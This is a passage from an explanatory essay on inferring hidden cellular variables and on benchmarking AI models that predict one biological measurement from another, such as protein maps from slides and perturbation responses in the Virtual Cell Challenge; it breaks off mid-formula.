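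A variable that is observable in principle can still be too hard to calculate accurately in practice. In a chain of ten variables, each driving the next, calculating the first from the last requires taking a rate of change nine times in a row, and each step amplifies the measurement noise.

Takens's theorem, which the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981, shows that a record of one variable can sometimes be enough even without the equations. A single photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two photographs in quick succession do. In the same way, several past values of one variable can stand in for variables that nobody measured. If the system's state has d dimensions, the theorem uses a list of 2d + 1 readings, taken at intervals of τ:

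y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ), …, y(t − 2dτ)

For almost any system and almost any measured variable y, each possible state of the system gives a different list. The theorem requires that the system follow fixed, deterministic rules, that its states form a smooth, bounded space, and that the readings contain no noise. "Almost any" excludes cases like the film of the enzyme, where the hidden variable has no effect on the measured one. Later mathematicians relaxed some of these conditions, but the theorem is still hard to apply to cells because their molecules collide at random, their surroundings keep changing, and nobody knows what d is.

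The amount of data needed can also be enormous. A record that distinguishes ten levels along each dimension has to cover 1,000 combinations if d is 3 and ten billion if d is 10. Single-cell sequencing can't provide such a record at all, because it gives only one reading per cell.

Even when the theorem applies, it provides a distorted, unlabeled copy of the system's states. A researcher could tell that a neutrophil had returned to an earlier state, but not that its enzyme activity was five units. Converting the list of readings into enzyme activity requires either the equations or paired data from some cells in which someone measured both.

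In *Inferring the structures of signaling motifs from paired dynamic traces of single cells*, Haggerty and Purvis (2021) tried to infer both the equations and a hidden variable. They simulated 50 cells in which a signal X affected a response Z, partly through an intermediate Y. They gave their program only X and Z over time. It tested 402 possible circuits with 40,000 random settings and looked for connections that recurred in the best-fitting circuits. Every connection given more than 50 percent confidence was correct.

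For another simulated circuit, the program found a different arrangement that produced the same behaviour, so the circuit was not identifiable from its behaviour. On real yeast cells, the program's answers agreed with earlier models, but they became less certain when Haggerty and Purvis paired the signal from one cell with the response from another. That loss of certainty supports Plesa's demand to follow individual living cells, although this experiment needed only two fluorescent colours.

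### Whether a model can add information

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any analysis can get from data. Let X be the side of a neutrophil on which its steering enzyme is active, let Y be everything a laboratory recorded about the cell, and let Z be the output of a program that sees only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If left and right are equally likely and the records allow a correct guess 75 percent of the time for either side, they contain about 0.19 of the one bit needed to be certain. No program can turn that into 0.2, however many steps it takes.

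The inequality weakens the optimists' case less than it may seem to, because it limits how much information a program can extract from the data but doesn't show how close today's methods come to that limit. If they extract a tenth of the information in existing data, a better program could extract ten times as much without violating the inequality. The limit also applies only if the program has no relevant information besides Y.

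Outside knowledge can make it possible to calculate a hidden quantity from measurements that aren't enough on their own. Suppose somebody encodes a yes-or-no answer by tossing a coin and reversing the answer if it lands heads. Neither the coded answer nor the coin toss alone contains any information about the original answer, but together they determine it. Similarly, an average count of ten RNA copies isn't enough to calculate how fast a cell makes RNA, unless the decay rate is known from another experiment. An AI that has read the whole biological literature may know many facts that can be combined with measurements in this way.

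An AI model can't create new measurements from its own output. *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten, discusses the hope that AI could fill gaps in scientific data by generating more. Feeding a model's output back into the same model, with the same goal, is like trying to build a perpetual motion machine, because no new information enters the loop. A few times a year, a colleague of Listgarten's hears from doctors who have fewer than 2,000 MRI scans and want a generative model to produce more.

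Listgarten doesn't reject all synthetic data, but thinks anyone who uses it should be able to explain where the new information comes from. One source is human knowledge, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its structure. Researchers can use this fact by adding rotated copies of known structures to a training set. They could get the same benefit by building the fact into the model, so the information comes from the fact, not the copies. Physics simulations are another source, since they can give a model the consequences of known laws where experimental data are scarce. A separate check on the model's output can also help. For example, a chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won.

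Simulators do add real information, but it is about the laws someone programmed into them. A simulator of RNA production could generate a million cells at each setting of a and g, and a model trained on them might learn to estimate these rates extremely well from labelled RNA. But given only the unlabelled counts from a real neutrophil, the model still couldn't determine whether a and g were 10 and 1 or 100 and 10.

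The same applies to the "Virtual Instruments" that Bunne and colleagues hope will run experiments inside virtual cells. Such an instrument could display an enzyme activity that nobody has measured. The reading would be informative if the training data and known laws determined it. Otherwise, it would be a guess that looked like a measurement. Biology has no quick, easy check equivalent to the rules of chess, so testing the guess usually requires an experiment.

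### Hidden common causes

Suppose the activities of genes A and B have a correlation of 0.5 across neutrophils. A may affect B, B may affect A, or an unmeasured signal may affect both. If the activities follow a normal distribution, each explanation can produce exactly the same data.

A perturbation can show whether A affects B, B affects A, or a hidden signal affects both. If CRISPRi lowers A by two standard deviations and A's effect on B explains the whole correlation, B will fall by about one standard deviation on average. In the other two cases, B won't change, and lowering B in turn would distinguish them. A hundred cells in each group would be enough to see effects this large clearly, without measuring or even identifying the hidden signal. The main requirement is that the knockdown of A affects B only through A, since a guide RNA that also hit another gene could give a misleading result.

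Inherited DNA variants can serve as natural perturbations, but they carry the same risk. A variant that lowers A is a poor test of A's effect on B if it also affects B by another route.

Timing offers weaker evidence. A cause has to come before its effect, and Maizels notes that seeing B follow A after a short delay in many cells, even though A starts at a different time in each, would be better evidence than an average across cells. But a hidden signal that switches on A quickly and B slowly would produce the same pattern. According to Maizels, existing methods for working out gene networks from single-cell data often do little better than guessing.

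Perturbations reveal only average effects. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 60 percent of patients recover with a drug and 50 percent recover without it. The drug may have cured 10 percent of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have cured 50 percent and prevented recovery in another 40 percent who would have recovered without it. A larger trial of the same kind would estimate the two percentages more precisely but couldn't show which of these happened. Doctors could avoid the harm if someone found a measurement that distinguished the two groups before treatment.

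## How well models predict one kind of measurement from another

Even without equations for a system such as a whole neutrophil, a model can sometimes learn to predict a hard measurement from an easy one, usually by training on samples that have both. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. This approach tends to work when the easy measurement carries enough information about the hard one and there are enough paired samples to learn from. However, some models do poorly after training on millions of paired cells, and at least one did well without any pairs.

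### Proteins from RNA

A method called CITE-seq counts RNA and some surface proteins in the same cell. Experimenters attach DNA tags to antibodies that each stick to one protein, then sequence the tags along with the cell's RNA. This gives a model thousands of cells with both measurements to learn from, though usually for at most one or two hundred proteins.

The model can predict a protein even when the RNA that codes for it isn't detected. Helper T cells carry a lot of the protein CD4 but so little CD4 RNA that sequencing often misses it. The model can still predict CD4 because RNA from other genes identifies the cell as a helper T cell. In effect, it has learned which kinds of cell usually carry the protein, so its prediction can be wrong when a cell is unlike others of its kind. For instance, HIV makes infected cells remove CD4 from their surface, and a model trained on healthy cells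 might still predict CD4 there.

Accuracy figures for such models can also mislead. Some proteins have many thousands of copies in almost every cell, and others have only a few. A model that predicted the average amount of each protein for every cell would therefore have a high correlation across proteins without predicting any differences between cells. A better test is to check, for each protein separately, whether the predictions are higher in the cells that have more of it.

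Protein activity is much harder to predict than protein amount. The activity of the enzyme that steers a neutrophil changes much faster than the cell's RNA, so even a billion paired measurements of the two might not improve predictions much.

### Proteins from stained slides

Hospitals routinely stain tumour slices with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that show the shapes of cells and their nuclei. According to Microsoft's *GigaTIME*, an H&E slide costs $5 to $10. Mapping a couple of dozen proteins in the same tissue with glowing antibodies can cost thousands of dollars. Doctors want these maps because the arrangement of immune cells and cancer cells can help predict whether immunotherapy will work.

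The GigaTIME model turns an H&E slide into virtual protein maps. Microsoft, the hospital network Providence and the University of Washington trained it on 40 million cells that had both H&E images and protein images, covering 21 proteins. They then applied it to slides from 14,256 cancer patients. *Multimodal AI generates virtual population for tumor microenvironment modeling* (2025) reports 1,234 statistically significant associations between the predicted proteins and mutations, cancer stage and survival.

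The team repeated the analysis on 10,200 patients from a public archive, and the average protein levels GigaTIME predicted for each cancer subtype had a correlation of 0.88 with those it predicted for the Providence patients. This shows that the model's predictions are consistent, which they would also be if it made the same mistakes in both groups. Suppose tumours with a certain mutation have oddly shaped nuclei, and GigaTIME wrongly predicts a protein from that shape. The analysis would then show a false association between the mutation and the protein in both groups. Checking for such errors requires measuring the actual protein in at least some of these tumours.

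*A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026) compared predicted with measured proteins in colorectal tumours. It introduces a rival model, MUPAD, so GigaTIME's scores may be lower than a neutral test would give:

| Model | Average correlation within small patches | Average correlation at slide level |
|---|---|---|
| MUPAD | 0.238 | 0.464 |
| GigaTIME | 0.198 | 0.339 |
| HistoPlexer | 0.071 | 0.192 |

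At a correlation of 0.2, predictions account for about 4 percent (0.2²) of the variation in a protein's level. The models did better at slide level than within patches. The weaker results within patches matter because the main reason to map proteins is to see which cells are next to each other.

MUPAD's slide-level correlation was 0.59 for E-cadherin, a protein that holds the cells of surface tissues together, and 0.55 for keratins, which give those cells their structure. Both are well above its average of 0.46. One would expect this if the information in the slide limited the model's accuracy, because a pathologist can recognise these cells by their shape, while many kinds of immune cell look alike.

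Models also have trouble with unfamiliar slides. *spora* (2026) tested GigaTIME, HistoPlexer and a third model, ROSIE, on four outside collections of tissue and calls their performance limited. *Histopathology-centered Computational Evolution of Spatial Omics* (2026) also reports that ROSIE has difficulty with slides from other hospitals and with other measurement technologies. The number of training pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A more recent model, HEX, predicts 40 proteins after training on about 755,000 paired image tiles, but *AI-enabled virtual spatial proteomics from histopathology for interpretable biomarker discovery* reports that the tiles came from only ten lung cancer patients. For learning how patients differ, this dataset is closer to ten samples than to 755,000. HEX's developers tested it much more widely, on 372 tumour samples and then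 on 206 more from 34 types of tissue.

A model also can't be relied on for proteins outside its training pairs. When *CellPlex* (2026) tested GigaTIME without further training, only 7 to 14 of the proteins in each collection were among those it predicts. Another model, Eva, uses a text description of the gene to try to predict a protein it wasn't trained on. This might work for proteins that closely resemble those in its training data, but there is less reason to trust it for others.

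The data processing inequality implies that GigaTIME's virtual image can't contain more information about a particular patient than the slide does, apart from what the model learned from other patients' protein maps. The image may still be useful because it presents the result in a form a doctor can read. But a model trained directly on slides might predict survival just as well without virtual proteins. *HEmIF-Bench* (2026) tests this by comparing five virtual staining models with UNI2, a general model of H&E slides. It describes itself as a way to track when virtual staining will deliver "genuine value beyond routine histology", which suggests this hasn't reliably happened yet. In the same benchmark, a model that predicts 16 proteins did better overall than one that predicts 50.

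### RNA from scattered light

When laser light hits a cell, a tiny share of the light changes energy by making chemical bonds vibrate. The pattern of these changes, called a Raman spectrum, has peaks for some kinds of molecule. *Single-cell Raman profiling of B cell differentiation and leukemic transformation* gives lipids, nucleic acids and a protein called cytochrome c as examples. The spectrum doesn't have a peak for each gene, but recording it leaves the cell alive, so an experimenter can measure the same cell again later.

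*Live-cell omics with Raman spectroscopy* describes Raman2RNA, a method for predicting a living cell's RNA profile from its Raman spectrum. Kobayashi-Kirshvink and colleagues recorded spectra from thousands of mouse cells that were turning into stem cells, then used fluorescent probes to count the RNA of nine genes in the same cells. A neural network learned to predict the RNA levels of those nine genes from the spectrum. Another program, Tangram, used the nine predictions and data from separately sequenced cells to fill in the rest of the profile.

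The pairs therefore covered nine genes, and the predictions for thousands of others depend on how genes vary together in the sequenced cells. These predictions are often good because genes switch on and off in large groups as a cell changes type. They would be poor if a drug changed a gene without affecting any of the nine, or made genes vary together in a new way.

Kobayashi-Kirshvink and colleagues also followed living mouse stem cells as they developed into different types. By 48 hours they could see the cells diverging, which sequencing does not readily detect. The model had learned about RNA from ordinary RNA measurements, so its advantage probably came from following the same cells over time. By Plesa's criteria, Raman2RNA works on living cells and is fairly broad, but it isn't fast, because it still predicts RNA.

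### Brain activity from wiring

In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Many people hoped such diagrams would show how nervous systems work, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described wiring as probably necessary for that but perhaps not sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring between neurons predicts their activity. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and tracked the responses of the others with a protein that glows when neurons are active. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head, and found clear evidence of a signal in 1,310.

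They compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the overall R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

A wiring diagram doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measured responses, without adding any connections to the diagram. This is much like training on paired data. The fit improved but was still poor, so better values for the known connections weren't enough to explain the responses.

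Part of what was missing was signaling outside synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals directly to each other. Neurons can also release molecules that drift to more distant cells. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. The clearest case was the neuron RID. When Randi and colleagues activated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the wiring predicted none would. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent.

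The simulation's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond may explain some of the mismatch. The worms were also unusual, since the experimenters had engineered them and held them still. But neither problem easily explains why RID's signals faded in the mutants.

Once biologists knew that drifting signals mattered, they could infer some of them from other data. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines records of which genes each neuron uses with laboratory tests of which signalling molecules bind to which receptors. The result is a draft map of which neurons could be signalling to which others. Some of Randi and colleagues' measurements agree with predictions of this kind, including the prediction that the two AVD neurons could signal to each other despite having little or no wiring between them.

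Wiring predicted neural activity much better in the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram showed which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and gene activity indicated which connections excite and which inhibit. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The team estimated these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity.

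They then compared the network's activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. The ten versions that were best at detecting motion, taken together, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the T4 and T5 neurons as detectors of moving edges. When the unknown numbers were random, the network still predicted most preferences for light or dark correctly, but it was poor at predicting which neurons detect motion in which direction, because those predictions needed both the wiring and the task.

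So a model can sometimes do without paired data if somebody knows what the system is for, but that condition is hard to meet. This part of a fly's brain fairly clearly detects motion, whereas nobody could train a model of the worm's whole head on a single task. The fly model's test was also easier in some ways, since it mostly had to predict what kind of stimulus a neuron prefers, while the worm simulation had to predict the size of thousands of responses. The fly model also leaves out drifting signals, which may matter more in other circuits.

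Even in the fly, the wiring and the task did not fully determine how each neuron responds. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, which gave different predictions for a neuron called T4c. It detected upward motion in one group, which is correct, and downward motion in another. In a third, it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct group did less than half a percent better than the one with the direction reversed. A recording of T4c would be enough to choose between the groups and to establish how two other types of neuron respond to light and dark.

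In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran describes a more general version of this result, from work with Ashok Litwin-Kumar. One simulated network, the "teacher", stands in for a brain. A "student" network has the same wiring, but the properties of its neurons and synapses are unknown. Training the student to perform the teacher's task often produces internal activity that differs from the teacher's. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory helps choose which neurons to record.

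This is encouraging for people who hope that a few measurements and a good model can replace many measurements. But the student model has the teacher's complete wiring. A student model of the worm's brain would lack the drifting signals, so a few recordings might show that the model was wrong without showing how to correct it.

Harder tasks may help narrow the possibilities for a network's internal activity. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. They found that networks trained on more complex tasks had more similar internal activity, although their connection strengths differed more.

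### What sister cells reveal

Randi and colleagues could look for drifting signals because biologists already knew such signals existed. An experiment can also show that a hidden variable matters even when nobody knows what it is.

Suppose a group of young blood cells have identical RNA, and half will become neutrophils and half monocytes (both white blood cells). Each cell divides, and an experimenter puts the two sisters in separate dishes. If RNA contains everything that affects a cell's fate, the sisters' fates are like separate coin tosses and will match half the time. Now suppose sisters also inherit some hidden property that gives each cell a 90 percent chance of becoming a neutrophil in half of the pairs, and a 10 percent chance in the other half. Sisters will then match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

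More generally, let h be the chance that a cell from a given family becomes a neutrophil, and let p be the average of h across families with the same RNA. Then

P(match) = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × Var(h)

where Var(h) is the variance of h between families. If sisters match more often than p² + (1 − p)², something other than the measured RNA is affecting their fate, and the size of the excess shows how strongly. Twin studies use similar reasoning to estimate the influence of genes without identifying any of them.

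*Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues, 2020) used this reasoning in the barcode experiment that found fate biases that RNA sequencing did not detect. The team used machine learning to test how well a cell's early RNA predicted its fate, and found that sister cells shared the same fate more often than those predictions could explain.

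The method can't detect a hidden property that sister cells don't share. It can also overestimate how much information RNA leaves out, because sequencing catches only a fraction of each cell's RNA copies, and some of the "hidden" information may be in the copies it missed. Better RNA measurements would recover only that part.

The experiment gave biologists reason to look for a missing factor, and the way cells package their DNA was an obvious candidate. Jindal, Adil and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi*, developed barcodes that they could read both in RNA sequencing and in a method that shows which stretches of DNA are open for use. They measured mouse blood-forming cells after two and a half days and their relatives' fates after five. A model that used early RNA predicted the fate correctly 75.6 percent of the time, and one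 that used open DNA was correct 72.7 percent of the time. Using both raised accuracy to 86.5 percent, eliminating almost half of the errors made with RNA alone.

Some of that gain may come from measuring two cells instead of one. Jindal and colleagues couldn't take both measurements from the same cell, so they combined the RNA of one cell with the open DNA of a related cell. Two noisy measurements of a cell family are better than one, even if both are of the same kind. But DNA packaging probably does carry extra information, because it can change before RNA does. In a separate experiment on connective tissue cells, a stretch of DNA linked to a gene called *Vegfd* had opened by day 3 in cells heading for one fate, while the gene's RNA didn't noticeably change until day 12.

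Family trees of cells can also help a model when nobody knows what related cells have in common. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* describes a method that keeps adding small edits to cells' DNA as a mouse embryo grows. Cells pass these edits to their descendants, so shared edits show which cells are related. The method resolved about 75 percent of cell divisions across more than 1.4 million cells from 16 embryos.

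Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context*, trained a model on such trees to predict the RNA profiles of a cell's ancestors and descendants from those of its relatives. With it, they found several cases where cells from different origins came to have similar RNA, which methods that used RNA alone had missed. Although the model was trained only on normal embryos, many of its predictions about the effects of disabling genes agreed with experiments, including one on the heart gene *Tbx5*. But sequencing had destroyed every cell in the trees, so nobody could compare the predicted ancestors with real ones, and they had to test that part of the model on simulated and partly simulated families.

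## Whether more data of the same kind makes cell models accurate

Predicting how cells respond when a gene is turned up or down is the fairest test of the claim that more data makes cell models accurate. Laboratories have already sequenced tens of millions of cells with altered genes, and anyone can test a model on results withheld from its training. The model has to predict only RNA, which existing instruments can measure. Failure here would therefore be stronger evidence against the claim than failure to predict an enzyme's activity in a moving neutrophil.

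### Simple predictions that are hard to beat

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models on four datasets in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Two of the models, GEARS and CPA, were built to predict the effects of perturbations. The other five (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of cells before being adapted to a particular task.

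The first test used a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted RNA levels for the remaining pairs. Their main rival was an additive baseline:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Each y is an average RNA profile on a logarithmic scale. If A alone doubles a gene's RNA and B alone triples it, the baseline predicts that the two together will raise it sixfold. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this baseline, which uses no data on pairs.

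Adding two genes' separate effects can never reveal an interaction, where the genes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest. Interactions are one of the main reasons to want a complicated model. The data contained 5,035 of them, out of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, but no model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline finds some because most interactions make the combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and a prediction of no change is also smaller than that sum. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did.

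The second test involved single genes that were absent from the training data. One baseline simply predicted the average profile across all the training perturbations. Another was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of RNA levels, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G contains ten numbers for each measured gene, P contains ten for each perturbed gene, and b is each measured gene's average RNA level across perturbations. Fitting the model means finding the 100 numbers in W. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

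The same linear model consistently performed best when its P came from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Gene descriptions that foundation models had learned from large cell atlases added little. This supports one part of the argument for scale, that models learn more from perturbed cells than from unaltered ones.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so they are less likely to have handled the models unfairly. Their four datasets cover only two cell lines, but other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that their own simple baseline beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets from five cell lines, and the averages did about as well.

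### The dispute over scoring

Defenders of the models reply that the usual scores reward a model for predicting the average. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, trace the problem to two causes. One affects a popular score called Pearson delta, which is the correlation

r(μᵖ − μᶜ, μ̂ᵖ − μᶜ)

where μᵖ is the measured average profile after perturbation p, μ̂ᵖ is the predicted profile, and μᶜ is the average profile of control cells. Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that have nothing to do with the particular gene. Suppose these shared differences account for 64 percent of the variation in a typical response. Somebody who predicts the average response for every perturbation will then get a correlation of about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) without knowing which gene the experimenters altered.

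Chance errors in the control cells make this worse, according to *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction*. If the control sample contains too little RNA from some gene, the predicted and measured changes for that gene will both look too high, so they will appear to agree even if the prediction is worthless.

The other cause affects scores that average the error over all genes. Suppose a knockdown changes 30 of 8,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change for any gene gives a mean squared error of about 0.004 (30/8,000). A model that gets all 30 right but is wrong by 0.1 for every other gene has an error of about 0.010, so it scores worse even though it finds the changes a biologist wanted to know about.

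Mejia and colleagues proposed scoring predictions with more weight on genes that respond differently to the perturbation being predicted than to other perturbations. They also estimated the highest score a model could be expected to reach by splitting the cells that received each perturbation in half and using one half to predict the other. Predicting the average no longer scored well with this weighting, and GEARS made more varied and accurate predictions when they trained it on the weighted error. Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 datasets and 13 scores in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. On the scores that best separated good predictions from bad ones, deep learning beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

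Both sides can be right, because a model can beat an uninformative baseline and still be far from accurate. The weighted scores take their weights from the measured response, so they only lightly penalize a model that wrongly predicts changes in hundreds of unaffected genes. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, raise a similar objection to scoring only the most affected genes, which leaves out the unaffected ones.

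The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on foundation models and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use. A laboratory that wants a shortlist of genes to test needs the genes ranked correctly but can tolerate errors in the size of the predicted effects. To replace the experiment with a model, it would need both the ranking and the sizes to be right.

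### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute runs an annual contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, to publicly measure progress in cell models. For the 2025 contest, it knocked down (reduced the expression of) 300 genes, one at a time, in a line of human embryonic stem cells and sequenced about 300,000 cells. Entrants received some of the results and predicted the rest. Three scores decided the ranking: the average error across all genes, the share of affected genes that a model identified, and a "discrimination" score for whether each prediction was closer to the correct response than to the responses to other knockdowns.

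Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every entry had a larger average error than the baseline. The scoring rules partly explain this. An entry that did worse than the baseline on average error scored zero on that measure, no matter how much worse it did, so contestants had no reason to keep the error small. LaPierre calculates in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that the other nine entries in the top ten had even larger errors.

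The discrimination score also gave contestants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one knockdown raises a gene's expression by 2 units and another raises it by 0.5. A prediction of 20 for the first knockdown is 18 units from the right answer and 19.5 from the wrong one, so it is 1.5 units closer to the right one, just as a perfect prediction would be. A cautious prediction of 1 is closer to the wrong answer, so the score penalized it but not the tenfold exaggeration.

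Noise in the data limited how well any model could score on finding affected genes. LaPierre, who entered the contest, split the cells for each knockdown into halves, used one half to predict the other, and scored only about 39 percent, so a model that scored 30 percent would have been doing well. Many of the supposedly affected genes had almost no RNA in either group, and one or two stray molecules were enough for a gene to be counted as affected.

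LaPierre's entry was a simple regression based on the assumption that two knockdowns with similar effects in other cell lines would have similar effects in stem cells. It came 38th out of more than 1,200 and first for Pearson correlation, and it beat all the deep learning models LaPierre had tried, including Arc's own STATE. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a foundation model with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to the training perturbations. LaPierre suspects that the complicated models, like the regression, mostly learn which knockdowns resemble each other. Nobody had a good way to predict the effects of knockdowns that behaved differently in stem cells than in other lines.

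### Cell lines that no entrant had seen perturbed

Many of the cells that matter most in medicine, such as neutrophils, can't be grown and altered gene by gene in large numbers, so a model for them has to learn from other cell types. The 2026 contest came closer to this problem than the first one had. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants had to predict the effects of knockdowns in six new cell lines, given only the names of the genes and RNA profiles of cells that had received a harmless guide. Three lines were for practice and three for the final ranking. Arc released no training set but let entrants use any other data, and it combined six scores into an overall score that would be harder to game.

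DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press report on the results and on Arc's analysis of them, gives the leading scores:

| Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab | 0.4399 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies and 86 cell contexts |
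| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | More than 37 million cells, partly from its own experiments |

Illumina (2026) credits the atlas in the headline of its announcement. The company sells sequencing equipment, so it has an interest in that explanation. Still, its lead of 0.105 was large compared with the 0.0198 between second place and seventh.

Comparing the other two teams may be more informative. Xaira Therapeutics' *Dataset* lists 25.6 million perturbed cells from only seven contexts, two of which are the same T-cell line at rest and after stimulation. FlowState, which had no laboratory, used public data covering 86 contexts and finished slightly ahead. Across the three teams, the number of contexts predicts the ranking better than the number of cells in the largest private collection. This is weak evidence, because the teams also used different methods. FlowState spent much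 of its effort making results from different laboratories comparable. Changing only how a model turns average responses into simulated single cells could also move a score by 0.004, about half the gap between second and third.

All the leading teams whose methods DeepTech describes in detail started with measured responses to the same knockdowns in other cell lines, then adjusted them for the new line. Even Xaira, which has a large foundation model, combined its predictions with measurements. This approach made sense because 298 of the 300 test genes already appeared in data from two other lines, so the hard part was working out how the new cells would differ.

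Arc found that the models' predictions differed too little between cell lines. For the same knockdown, the ten best models in the practice round predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across cell lines, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said the models didn't yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

Noise could explain part of this gap. Random errors make two measured responses look less alike than they are, while a model's predictions can be free of such errors. If similarity behaves like a correlation, and two repeats of the experiment in the same cell line agreed at only 0.7, a measured similarity of 0.55 would correspond to a true one of about 0.79 (0.55/0.7). The lower predictions would be about right. If repeats agreed at 0.95, the true similarity would be about 0.58, and the models would be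 missing much of what makes each cell type distinct.

The models' other main error is predicting changes in too many genes, and noise is a less convincing explanation for it. A typical knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes in the practice lines, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's about 122 to 136. Such errors could mislead anyone who used the predictions to work out which genes control which. Alwani and Wang tested four models for this purpose in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* and found that exaggerated effects made the recovered gene networks worse.

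The models also did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain cancer line in which a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines. This is a drawback for medical use, where the cells that respond unusually are often the ones of interest.

### More cells or better measurements of each cell

More data can mean more cells or more RNA copies counted in each cell. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*. They trained 1,670 models on RNA, images and protein sequences with varying amounts of noise. For the RNA models, they discarded some of the counted copies to imitate a less sensitive instrument. They then measured how much information a model's summary of each cell contained about something the model hadn't seen, such as the cell's surface proteins, the age of the embryo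 it came from, or the RNA of a related or neighbouring cell.

The results closely followed this formula:

I(η) = I_max − ½ log₂ [(η/η̄ + 1) / (η/η̄ + 2^(−2 I_max))]

Here, I is the information in bits, and I_max is the information the model would get from noiseless measurements with the same number of cells. The signal-to-noise ratio, η, is proportional to the number of RNA copies counted per cell. The reference value, η̄, is the signal-to-noise ratio at which perfect measurements could add at most half a bit, so a model with a low η̄ tolerates noise well.

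If I_max is 2 bits, a signal-to-noise ratio of a tenth of the reference value gives about 0.62 bits. Raising it tenfold, to the reference value, gives 1.54 bits, and another tenfold rise gives 1.94. The first rise adds more than twice as much information as the second. Sequencing can also raise the ratio only so far. If a method already captures one in ten of a cell's RNA copies, capturing all of them would raise the ratio only tenfold.

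Whether current data are good enough depends on the task. Gowri and colleagues found that existing measurements were nearly sufficient for determining a mouse embryo's age. But their best-performing model, scVI, would still predict surface proteins and the RNA of a neighbouring cell better if more RNA copies were measured per cell. Another model, Geneformer, was less affected by noise but captured 0.4 to 1.4 fewer bits of information even from clean data. Models of protein sequences lost little information until errors affected about one amino acid in a thousand, a far higher error rate than that of modern sequencing.

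Adding cells helped less than one might expect. Performance followed a separate law,

I(N) = I_∞ − (N/N_sat)^(−s)

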